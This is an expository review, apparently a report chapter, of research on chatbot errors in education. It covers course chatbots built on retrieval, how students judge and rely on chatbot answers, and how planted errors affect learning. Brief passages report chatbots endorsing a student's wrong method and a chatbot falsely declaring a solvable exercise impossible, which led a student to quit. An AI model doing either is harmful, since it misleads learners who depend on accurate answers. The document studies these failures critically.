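Often the model reads the right evidence but fails to cite it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested medical answers in which models had to back each claim with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully established 37% of its claims. When another model looked for the missing evidence in the sections Opus had read, the figure rose to 85%.

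Amani and colleagues saw something similar in everyday conversations. Depending on the chatbot, between 14% and 53% of claims were based on a page the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. At least 15–20% were based on no retrieved page and presumably came from the model's memory. Those claims were also less accurate. ChatGPT's averaged 2.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the reference beside them. So an unsupported sentence deserves more doubt, but Mara has to open the source to identify one.

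### Answering from course documents

A course chatbot searches only documents that a teacher has chosen. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. *Battling Botpoop using GenAI for Higher Education* (Thway, Recatala-Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Professor Leodar, which served a data science course at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in early 2024.

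First, software split the lecture notes, exercises and textbooks into passages. It turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map of meanings, so that passages about similar things lie close together. When a student asked a question, the software turned that into an embedding too and looked for the nearest passages. A common measure of closeness is

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|),

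where q is the question's embedding and p the passage's. To get q · p, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results; |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. With lists of just two numbers, a question at (1, 2) and a passage at (2, 4) score 1, the maximum, while the same question and a passage at (2, 1) score 0.8. The software then inserted the best passages into the text that it sent to the model, together with the question, and the model wrote an answer.

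Each step can fail. Splitting may put a rule in one passage and its exception in the next, and it works only on text that software can read. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that many older articles in the journal *Weather* exist online only as scanned images, so a search can't find phrases in them. A photograph of a lecturer's whiteboard has the same problem.

The search step finds passages that resemble the question, but they may not answer it. If Mara asks when her essay is due, last year's syllabus may match as well as this year's. If the lecturer never uploaded week 5, the nearest passage will come from another week.

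Inserting too little text also causes errors. In experiments with a small model that can run on a personal device, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that cited sources supported 45% of claims when the model was given 400 characters of each source, and 58% when it was given 1,500. Replacing the sources the model had found with the correct ones did not raise the 58%, so about two in five claims were still unsupported.

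A model given source passages still writes by producing likely continuations, and the passages only change which continuations are likely. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles on the Spanish plume to three tools: NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads, and Codex and Claude Code, two agents that run on the user's computer. The agents' 201 quotations were all accurate. NotebookLM altered the wording in 7 of its 101 quotations, and more than half of its accurate quotations weren't on the page it cited.

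All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But 84 articles mention it only in passing, and the tools wrongly classed between 40% and 79% of these as substantial discussions. When asked where the literature agrees, NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although its instructions forbade the word unless the articles demonstrated it. RAG also does not protect against errors in the documents. One tool described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do, but the original definition has warm, dry air above a moist layer.

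A chatbot with good components can still be mediocre. In a hypothetical case where each of the four steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the answer, the whole process works 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Thway and colleagues wrote that RAG reduces made-up answers but does not eliminate them. Their chatbot's 154 users asked 12,334 questions, about 80 each, with peaks before assessments. The researchers concluded that the chatbot improved learning, but their evidence was usage records, a survey of 34 students and focus groups with 15. Nearly all the surveyed students were positive, which shows that they liked the chatbot but not that they learned more. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out how often a course chatbot is wrong.

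### A law course and two engineering courses

In the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane describe their chatbot SmartTest, which quizzed students in a criminal law course in 2023. The teacher gave SmartTest the questions and model answers in advance, and it was supposed to lead students towards the answer by asking its own questions. About 35 students took part in each of five rounds.

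In the first three rounds, students worked through short scenarios, such as whether the accused was guilty of theft. Between 40% and 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback. In the last two rounds, the questions had short factual answers, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, and the share fell to between 6% and 27%. Sometimes SmartTest told a student that a wrong answer was right and then gave the correct one. A model answer gives the chatbot the right conclusion, but the chatbot must still judge whether a student's wording and reasoning are equivalent.

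SmartTest ran on GPT-4. Alimardani and Jane later tested newer models, such as GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on cases where SmartTest had given poor feedback. The newer models did not consistently do better and sometimes did worse. This is a little surprising, because a test made up of one model's failures should favor any replacement. The result doesn't show how the models of late 2026, which are far stronger, would do.

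In a survey, 76% of students still preferred having SmartTest to having no chance to practise, but only 27% preferred the chatbot's immediate feedback to feedback from a human tutor a day or more later. Nearly half preferred to wait for the tutor.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education*, built a RAG chatbot for courses in circuit analysis and signal processing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and 116 students used it in autumn 2025. It could comment on a student's solution, give hints on a homework problem, or answer general questions. The model used text versions of the circuit diagrams prepared in advance, so it didn't need to interpret drawings.

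The researchers checked 260 of its 27,242 answers by hand. Of these, 5.8% contained a factual error and 5.4% misjudged whether the student's work was correct. The most common failure, at 7.3%, was an answer that didn't suit the student, for example because it repeated what the student already knew or explained too much. The model made its factual and marking errors mainly because it checked numbers without a calculator or other outside tool, which the team plans to add. The researchers also attribute some hallucinations to gaps in the course materials, which more documents could fill.

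The error rate of 5.8% is per answer, so it can't be compared directly with SmartTest's 40–54%, which is per conversation. If errors are independent, a conversation with six answers at 5.8% each has about a 30% chance of containing at least one. The Georgia Tech students asked an average of 235 questions each. If the sample is representative, a student who asked that many would typically have met a dozen or more factual errors in one semester.

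Frequent users finished both courses with grades about 0.3 standard deviations higher than non-users. Xie and colleagues don't attribute this difference to the chatbot, because more motivated students may have used it more. In the signal processing course, occasional users did worse than non-users.

### Chatbots that teachers built themselves

Research teams developed SmartTest and the Georgia Tech tutor, but most teachers who set up a course chatbot write some instructions, attach a few files and share a link. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 217 chatbots that 85 educators built this way during an online training programme for university and college teachers. They used Playlab, a nonprofit website that requires no programming.

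Many of these chatbots never got beyond testing. The analysis covers the 35 that reached their intended users, mostly students, and the 900 conversations those users had with them between February 2025 and July 2026. Thirty-two of the chatbots (91%) had at least one file attached, such as a syllabus, rubric or textbook. Most ran on Claude models and the rest on GPT models.

The researchers listed 29 kinds of failure. One is incorrect content, such as telling a student that a wrong derivative is right. Another is ignoring the documents, such as grading an essay by generic criteria when the teacher has attached a rubric. Because the researchers had each teacher's instructions, they could also mark a chatbot down for not following them.

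Two of them first labelled the same 45 conversations separately. To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 90% of labels but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. The two researchers reached a κ of 0.71, then discussed their differences and agreed on joint labels. They wrote instructions for a model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its κ against the joint labels was 0.85, and the researchers had it label the other conversations.

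The model's 0.85 doesn't mean it judges better than people do, because the joint labels had already smoothed out individual quirks and were therefore easier to match. The researchers had also refined their definitions on those same 45 conversations. Finally, the figure pools all 29 failures, and if incorrect content was as common in the sample as in the whole collection, only four or five of the 45 conversations contained any. The results are good enough to show which failures are common, but the percentages are only approximate.

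The chatbot gave incorrect content in 10.1% of the 900 conversations. It skipped a step required by the teacher's instructions in 53.8% and broke an explicit limit set by the teacher in 16.6%. In 37.1%, it overloaded the student with information or with several questions at once. It ignored the attached documents in under 10%.

Only three of the 35 chatbots had no files, too few to tell whether files reduced errors. The 10.1% error rate counts conversations, which were short, with a median of seven messages, so the share of answers containing errors may be only a few per cent. The figures do show that attaching the textbook solves only part of the problem. A textbook gives a chatbot correct information, but it doesn't instruct the chatbot to ask for the student's attempt before explaining or to take one question at a time.

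Liu and colleagues then tried to fix the most common failures without changing the teachers' instructions. They built a wrapper, software that adds its own instructions around the teacher's. It made the chatbot introduce itself, kept a list of what the teacher wanted the student to do, and added a reminder about each of the six failures that had appeared in more than 10% of conversations. Giving the answer too early was not one of the six. They recruited 200 American college students online and randomly assigned each to one of the ten most-used chatbots, half with the wrapper and half without. The table shows the share of conversations with each failure.

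| Failure | Original chatbot | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gave too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a limit set by the teacher | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Didn't explain its role at the start | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Gave the answer too early | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The average number of targeted failures per conversation fell from 1.41 to 0.49, a large effect for a few paragraphs of extra instructions. The drop in incorrect content is especially welcome, but it comes from roughly ten conversations against two, so the true reduction could be much smaller or somewhat larger. The students were also paid to play a role, for a median of eight minutes, with no coursework of their own at stake. And the researchers wrote the wrapper to prevent the same failures that they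 used their model to count, so the results may somewhat overstate how much it improves conversations in general.

Nobody tested what the students learned. The last row of the table is a reason to run such a test, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes but gives the solution sooner may leave students knowing less.

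## Why students trust chatbot answers, and how often they notice errors

Suppose Mara asks a chatbot why red blood cells burst in pure water, and it replies that the cells pump in water to dilute their salt. That sounds sensible but is wrong, because the water seeps in by itself. To catch the mistake, Mara could judge the answer by what she already knows about cells, by how competent it sounds, or by whether it matches what she would have guessed. Failing that, she could check another source. Some questions also allow a quick test, as when a programming student runs the chatbot's code.

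Knowledge of the subject would best help a student notice a chatbot's errors, but she asked the chatbot because she lacked that knowledge. Partial knowledge can also mislead. In *VArsity* (2025), a study of ChatGPT in power engineering courses, one student solved a problem alone before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong result, and then didn't know how to proceed.

Fluency is an even poorer guide to accuracy, since chatbots write just as smoothly about things they haven't learned. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines a model's feedback on statistics exams and separates errors that students will probably notice from errors worded so convincingly that they probably won't. In one case, the model brought birds and fish into a question about dogs and cats, which might confuse students but was unlikely to convince them. In six others, it explained correlation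 without mentioning that Spearman's coefficient is suitable for ranked data, an omission that a beginner would have no reason to suspect.

If Mara and the chatbot made unrelated mistakes, a match between her guess and its answer would be good evidence that the answer was right. Suppose each is right on 70% of questions with four options, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. They would agree on the right answer 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on the same wrong one 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so an answer they agreed on would be right 94% of the time. But if both give the same wrong answers to the same 30% of questions, they always agree, and the shared answer is right only 70% of the time.

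Students and chatbots make some of the same mistakes. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, gave several models 70 multiple-choice questions from a German university course on data visualisation. When GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 didn't get a question fully right, it made the students' most common mistake about half the time.

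*The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) is named after a possible effect that combines the echo chamber, where people mostly hear views they share, with the filter bubble, where software selects what they see. Participants used either ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, or Google to find out how many LGBTQIA+ people held elected office in India and then in Ireland. Few people know such a number, but many expect it to be high or low, and a made-up figure that fits their expectation is easy to accept.

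A chatbot may also adopt a guess that the student typed. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi about errors they had seen. One reported giving a chatbot a worked solution and finding that it solved the problem the same way, even when the student's method was wrong. A student who takes this as confirmation is mistaken, because the chatbot has only repeated the student's own method.

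Novices most need quick tests and second sources, because these can expose an error even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. Many studies of students' trust recruit programmers, who can test a chatbot's answer by running the code, which history students can't do.

### Accepting wrong and unhelpful answers

In an early experiment, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (*Unreflected Acceptance*, 2024) gave 39 students of physics or related subjects at German universities half an hour to solve four problems from a physics competition for schools. Twenty-seven could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 12 could use Google. The researchers picked problems that ChatGPT could help with but not solve outright.

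The ChatGPT users rated its answers as they went along. They rated 47% as good, while physicists judged only 22% to be correct. The paper gives a "false-positive rate" of 57% and describes it as the share of all answers that students wrongly believed, but that share can't be higher than the 47% they approved of. The numbers fit if 57% is the share of approved answers that were wrong. Out of 100 answers, students approved of 20 of the 22 correct ones and 27 of the 78 wrong ones, and 27 ÷ 47 is 57%. Students therefore approved of about a third of the wrong answers and rated the rest neutral or bad.

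The ChatGPT users scored an average of 1.04 points out of 12, against 1.83 for the Google users. The ChatGPT users took 62% of their final answers from the chatbot. They pasted in the problem unchanged in 42% of their prompts, while Google users did so in 4% of their searches. Yet the two groups expressed about the same trust in their tools, rating the correctness of the answers at 58 for ChatGPT and 60 for Google on a scale from 0 to 100.

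It is harder to say that ChatGPT caused the lower scores, because Krupp and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and most of the Google users took part online. Both groups also did so badly that the problems were probably too difficult, as the researchers acknowledge. Current models are far better at physics, so a repeat of the study would need much harder problems to get as many wrong answers from them.

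School pupils may find judging answers harder still. For *Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 six science problems each, on paper, with a picture and a suggested question for ChatGPT. Half of the suggested questions left out essential information. In one problem, Emma wants to buy the toy easiest to recycle, and the picture shows the recycling codes on three toys. Asking "Which of these toys should Emma buy" doesn't help because ChatGPT can't see the picture, but asking which plastic code is easiest to recycle works well.

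Pupils could use the suggestion or write their own question, and could ask as many more as they liked. They rated each answer for whether it contained what the problem required, and the researchers did the same. To compare the ratings, the researchers used a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of poor answers accepted).

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A pupil who accepts 84% of good answers and 16% of poor ones has a d′ of about 2. A pupil who accepts 70% of both has a d′ of 0, because acceptance is then unrelated to quality.

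The pupils averaged 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They asked a follow-up question or rephrased the original after only 8% of poor answers. Afterwards they had to explain the solution in their own words and got 51% of the problems right, although ChatGPT could have helped with all of them.

The "poor" answers in this study were often vague rather than false. For example, if a pupil asked about the oldest fossils in a picture of rock layers, ChatGPT might reply that they usually lie several metres down, when the pupil needed to hear that they are in the deepest layer. The study therefore doesn't show how often pupils believe false statements. But pupils who knew nothing about fossils could still have noticed that such an answer didn't solve the problem by looking back at the worksheet.

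Pupils who felt confident about a topic beforehand were no better at judging the answers. They rated their own confidence, so perhaps they knew less than they thought. Pupils who reported more knowledge and use of AI were slightly worse at judging the answers (a correlation of −0.30).

### Telling students to look for mistakes

The power engineering students in *VArsity* had an advantage because their assignment was to find the errors. In spring 2025, 30 of them examined a solution by ChatGPT o1, then an advanced model, that contained three mistakes. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%, even though they were studying the subject at the time.

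Students did much better in an experiment at Duke University. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four short solutions by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism. One solution in each subject was wrong. The students had to accept or reject each solution without using AI. Thirty-six students rejected the wrong mechanics solution, and 34 rejected the wrong electricity and magnetism solution.

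Some of them also rejected correct solutions, 4 students in mechanics and 12 in electricity and magnetism. Overall, the students accepted 8% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21% of the right ones. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes them as worse at rejecting wrong solutions.) Pooling their judgements gives a d′ of about 2.2, far above the French pupils' 0.07.

Several things probably helped the students recognise errors. The questions came from standard tests of basic concepts, and every student had taken or was taking a course in at least one of the two subjects. Each solution was brief and ended in one of five options. The students also knew that their job was to judge the solutions, which people rarely think about when rushing to finish homework. The experiment shows that these students could recognise errors, but not that they would have looked for them unprompted.

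The same level of suspicion would work less well on a more accurate chatbot. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and a student judges them as the Duke group did, she will reject 4 or 5 of the wrong answers and about 20 of the 95 right ones, so most of her rejections will be mistaken. She may well become less suspicious as a result, which would be sensible, but she will then catch fewer of the errors.

Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36), and Abdelghani and colleagues found a similar pattern among pupils. Students who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations also tended to do worse, though that result could more easily be due to chance. Heavy use may weaken judgement, or students who are less sure of the subject may turn to AI more. Neither study shows which explanation is right, but both give reason to doubt that students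 learn to spot errors just by using chatbots a lot.

Stamatakis and colleagues studied how students use a chatbot's answers during a test. They had 36 master's students in data visualisation and 34 in computer vision take a multiple-choice test on their own course twice, with a break between attempts. Some students never saw the chatbot's answers, some saw them only the first time and some only the second. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave the answers with explanations, and a few of the answers were wrong. The table shows the students who took the test alone and then with the chatbot's answers.

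| Course | Score alone | Score with GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's own score | Match with GPT-4o, alone | Match with GPT-4o, after seeing its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisation (11 students) | 81% | 85% | 90% | 64% | 81% |
| Computer vision (9 students) | 95% | 94% | 84% | 87% | 91% |

In both courses, students moved towards the chatbot's answers. In data visualisation, where GPT-4o outscored the students, seven of the eleven improved and two got worse. In computer vision, where the students outscored GPT-4o, nobody improved and two got worse. There was no conclusive effect on scores across all the groups, and groups of nine and eleven are too small to establish one. The pattern is still what one would expect if students gave the chatbot's answers some weight without knowing when they were right.

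When surveyed, the computer vision students were also more sceptical of the chatbot than the data visualisation students, who were neutral to moderately trusting. Trust was lower in the course where the chatbot did worse, which is a modest sign of calibration, but the scepticism didn't lead anyone to a better score.

### The exercise with "no solution"

*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Hamburg in late 2023. The researchers gave 37 beginners a short program with a hidden flaw and asked them to write code that would use the flaw to crash the program, then to fix the flaw. Students could use a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, and 23 did. The researchers had designed the first part so that the chatbot would fail, and only about 9% of its 80 solutions to that part were correct.

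One student asked a chatbot for a solution several times and got only wrong ones. Eventually the chatbot replied that the program had no flaw and the exercise therefore had no solution. The student decided that the researchers had set an impossible task as a trick, perhaps for a psychology experiment, and quit. The exercise was solvable, and 62% of the participants completed all of it.

This happened even though students could quickly test code on the exercise website, which ran it automatically and reported whether it worked. The student could see that the chatbot's code kept failing, but a failed test doesn't show whether the code is wrong or the task is impossible. The chatbot said the task was impossible, and a beginner who had also failed to solve it might find that explanation more comforting.

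Others got stuck in a loop of submitting the chatbot's code, pasting the error message into the chat and submitting the next version, which also failed. Another student received a correct solution early on but made a mistake when copying it. When the copied code failed the test, the student concluded that the chatbot's solution was wrong and spent nine minutes asking for changes that it didn't need.

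GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current models would probably solve this exercise at once. But students will still give newer models problems that the models can't solve or that leave out a necessary detail. Rahe and Maalej saw only one student quit for this reason, so the case shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### After someone notices an error

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people in an online survey how hallucinations had affected their trust. Of those who answered, 49% reported no change, 20% slightly less trust and 31% much less. The survey ran between December 2024 and January 2025 and used mostly open questions. The researchers found participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. Nearly all lived in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, and most had jobs. Only 26% were students, so these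 figures may not hold for students in general.

The percentages also don't measure how people react when they catch an error, because they cover all 187 participants who used LLMs, and only 68% of these recalled encountering a hallucination. Some participants whose trust hadn't changed may therefore have had no error to react to, and others had been sceptical from the beginning. Some who lost a lot of trust did so during the survey, when they saw the researchers' example of a hallucination.

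Students who find an error in a chatbot's answer can reasonably trust chatbots as much as before if, for example, they already expected one answer in ten to be wrong, because they have learned very little from the error. They should trust chatbots much less if they had believed that the answers were copied from a reliable database. Several of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described chatbots as searching such a database.

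Some participants (11%) said that they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example to what was at stake. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". This mixes up two things. The stakes don't affect how likely an answer is to be right, which is what calibrated trust should follow. They do affect whether an answer is worth checking. Roughly, a check is worthwhile when

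chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose a student is using a chatbot to write an essay. Checking an answer takes her 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error she misses takes 30 minutes to fix later. If she asks about an obscure paper and the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking saves her an average of 2.4 minutes (0.1 × 0.8 × 30), slightly more than the 2 minutes it takes. If she asks a textbook question and the chance is 1%, checking saves only about 15 seconds. To decide which answers to check, she needs to know roughly how often the chatbot is wrong on each kind of question, which is hard to learn if she rarely finds out which answers were wrong.

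How a chatbot responds to its mistakes may also affect students' trust. In Rahe and Maalej's experiment, the chatbot's replies contained apologies in ten sessions, and 14 times in one session. Rahe and Maalej suggest that the apologies kept students asking for one more correction when they should have given up on the chatbot. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure trust during the sessions. Older research on automated systems found that people trusted a system more when they had an explanation of why it might make errors.

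Trust may also fall as students advance. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) describes an earlier survey in the United States and India in which students early in their degrees trusted AI assistants more than later-year students did. The later-year students may have caught more errors, or they may know enough to recognise them.

### Distrusting chatbots and relying on them anyway

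Few students say they trust chatbots blindly when researchers ask them. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) asked 61 students how much they trusted code written by an LLM to work. About 39% trusted it somewhat, 39% distrusted it, and nobody chose "highly trust". *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) found that computing students in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan agreed least with a statement about trusting AI output without verification. In 2024, people in focus groups run by Penn State researchers used ChatGPT to search for information but said they didn't trust the results.

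*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A student can have a lot of one and little of the other. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. A chatbot was available at any hour, and they could ask it stupid questions without being judged. One student knew that AI made mistakes but said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

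This general distrust does little to help a student judge any particular answer. Suppose Mara knows that 10 of her 100 answers are wrong but can't tell which. If she has no time to check, she should accept all 100, because rejecting 10 at random would remove about 1 wrong answer and 9 right ones. She could truthfully tell a pollster that she doesn't fully trust the chatbot and still behave like someone who does. The surveys and the experiments are therefore compatible, since most students don't believe that chatbots are always right but many can't recognise when they are wrong.

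In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying AI outputs, but students reported less progress in judging whether an output was accurate. One student who looked up data and citations in authoritative sources said, "my judgment is not yet that strong". In Ryser and colleagues' survey of mostly employed adults, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% sometimes did and 11% never did. Some who said they verified everything also mentioned relying on a chatbot's summaries without checking them.

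In Shoufan and Esmaeil's study, students made 96 usable comments about how they find errors, and 46% of these mentioned some form of verification. In the rest, students judged by the answer itself, for example by whether it seemed illogical, too general or unlike what they had expected. About 30% of the verification comments described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was. Only about a third of all the comments therefore described checking against another source or testing the answer.

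Asking a chatbot the same question again exposes some errors, because a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. But it doesn't expose mistakes that the model makes consistently. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, and on two of them it chose the same wrong option every time. A student who asked either of those questions three times would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

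Students can report only the errors they noticed. In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey, the most common complaint was about false or unsuitable references, followed by invented facts, and several students mentioned code that didn't work. Nonexistent papers and broken code are easy to discover, but students seldom notice a subtly wrong explanation of a concept, so they will rarely report such errors, however common they are.

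Ibitoye and Popoola (2026), in *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, surveyed 225 students, most of them in computing, between February and April 2026. They found that 84% reported receiving incorrect or confusing answers, and 35% agreed that they sometimes copied or relied on output without fully understanding it. These percentages may be based on few students. Ibitoye and Popoola report that 166 students answered such questions, but every percentage they give for the difficulties matches a whole number of students out of 31.

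The researchers also asked students to describe their most effective strategy. Of the 111 strategies mentioned, 46 involved giving the chatbot more context and only 16 involved verification. The researchers conclude that students put more effort into steering chatbots than into checking them. The wording of the question probably exaggerates the difference, because it was about getting useful results, and checking comes after that. However, the researchers' example of verification is a student using the chatbot to check answers when there is no answer key, so some of the 16 strategies may not have involved another source.

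Chat logs record behaviour directly, but they do not show whether a student checked an answer elsewhere, such as in a textbook. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examines the conversations of 36 students and finds signs of checking or questioning the answers in only 7. Many conversations ended after the chatbot gave an unsupported citation or mentioned that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Some of those students may have looked elsewhere, and others may have given up.

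Some students rely instead on a person they trust. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students were wary of AI-written study materials until they saw that a teaching assistant they knew had verified them. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). This is reasonable when students can't judge the material themselves, but no teaching assistant has checked the answers they get directly from ChatGPT.

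### When a program can check the answer

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, studied trust in a setting where checking takes almost no effort. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto solved problems in Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what the code should do and a verifier tries to prove that it does. Each student solved one problem with GPT-4.1 and another without it, in random order. Their grades averaged 17.4 out of 20 with the chatbot and 9.4 without. (The text of the paper also gives the difference as 5.04 points, which doesn't match these averages.)

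Despite this large improvement, only seven students said they trusted the chatbot's answers during the exercise. Two of them explained that they could check its suggestions with the verifier. Another, who was tired and got working code quickly, reported strong trust. Most of those who distrusted it mentioned errors in its code, and two complained that it was overconfident when wrong.

One student wrote no code without the chatbot and scored zero, then scored 19 with it, but still distrusted it and had little confidence in the solution. Carreira and colleagues treat this as a case where trust did not match performance. The student had good reason for doubt, though, because the solution was close enough to correct to earn a high grade from a human marker but had not passed the verifier, so it was not proved correct.

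Another student, however, failed to recognise a working solution as correct and began telling the chatbot to change it. The verifier could have shown that the solution worked, but the student still had to run it and understand the result.

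## What wrong answers do to learning

A student who misses a chatbot's mistake may still solve the problem, or may forget the false answer by the next day. To measure how errors affect learning, researchers have to control which answers are wrong. An ordinary trial, such as one with Turkish high-school pupils whose chatbot tutor made mistakes, can't separate the effect of the errors from the other effects of having help. Two teams that did control the errors presented their results at the same conference in Palermo in July 2025. One found serious harm, while the other found that people who got only wrong feedback learned more than people who got no feedback.

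### A statistics lesson with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it on a website like those that host large online courses. Their 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot anything. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. The researchers programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the topic for everyone except a comparison group. Participants could report a problem with any answer by clicking a button below it, and the researchers paid them a small bonus for doing so.

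Learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors averaged between 25% and 30% on the practice problems, while the comparison group averaged between 60% and 66%.

These scores measure how well students did with the chatbot's help, not how much they learned. Someone who copied a false statement into a practice problem might have forgotten it an hour later. But Li and colleagues also report that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. A learner who trusts the chatbot and keeps getting problems wrong will tend to blame themselves, which would explain the loss of self-efficacy.

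The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random. One group might therefore have known more statistics from the start. The researchers used Bayesian causal inference, which starts with a range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. This method can adjust only for differences between learners that the researchers measured. Still, an unmeasured difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

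Errors lowered scores most among learners who knew less about the subject and among women, though the difference for women has no obvious explanation. People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. The finding about experience seems to conflict with the results for the Duke engineering students and the French pupils, among whom those who used AI more were worse at judging its answers. Perhaps people learn from experience that a chatbot can be wrong, but don't learn to tell when it is.

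Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and beginners notice few conflicts. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are first learning a concept and introducing them later, when the students are revising for a test. The larger losses among beginners support this suggestion, though comparing early and late use in the same course would test it better.

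### Ten errors in a hundred conversations

If 100 student conversations with course chatbots resemble the ones that Liu and colleagues analysed, about 10 will contain an error. At a reporting rate of 15%, students would leave eight or nine of these errors unreported.

The two rates come from different settings. Liu and colleagues counted the mistakes that teachers' own chatbots made in everyday use, whereas Li and colleagues planted errors in an online lesson and paid people to report them. Students without a button for reporting errors or a bonus for doing so would probably report fewer. But a real chatbot's mistakes may sometimes be more obvious than planted ones.

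Learners who don't report an error don't necessarily believe it. They may notice something odd and not bother to click, or look the matter up in the textbook. The scores in Li's study are consistent with this happening quite often. Using the middle of each range, about 63 of 100 attempts succeeded without errors and about 28 of 100 succeeded with them. If the errors never helped anyone, roughly 44% of the attempts that would have succeeded without an error (28 ÷ 63) still succeeded with one, about three times the share of errors that learners reported. So if each of the 10 errors concerned a problem that the student would otherwise have solved, the errors would spoil five or six of those problems, not eight or nine.

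### Feedback that was always wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports an experiment with an intelligent tutoring system, a program that sets problems and responds to a student's attempts. The 252 participants worked on 12 maths problems covering three learning objectives. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups got feedback from an LLM, which was always accurate for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group got no feedback. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

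The researchers calculated

learning gain = average post-test score − average pre-test score.

People who got entirely accurate feedback improved significantly, and so did people whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups also gained significantly more than the group without feedback. People whose feedback was wrong half the time neither improved significantly nor gained significantly more than the group without feedback. But feedback that was always wrong also led to more confusion and more time on the task than no feedback did.

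The pre-test and post-test for each lesson used the same two questions. People often do better on a question they have seen before, but this can't explain the difference between the groups, since those without feedback also saw the questions twice. Still, the gain may not carry over to new questions, which would have tested understanding better. Someone who has puzzled over how to find the slope of a particular line may get that question right the second time and fail on a new line.

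It is also easy to improve on no feedback. The Hechinger Report describes an earlier experiment, by two members of the same team, in which 274 adults solved maths problems online. The researchers removed ChatGPT's wrong solutions and used the rest as hints. People who could see these hints improved by 17%, compared with less than 12% for those who could see hints by human tutors. Those without hints scored about the same before and after. If people left alone with maths problems learn almost nothing, anything that makes them look at a problem again may produce a gain.

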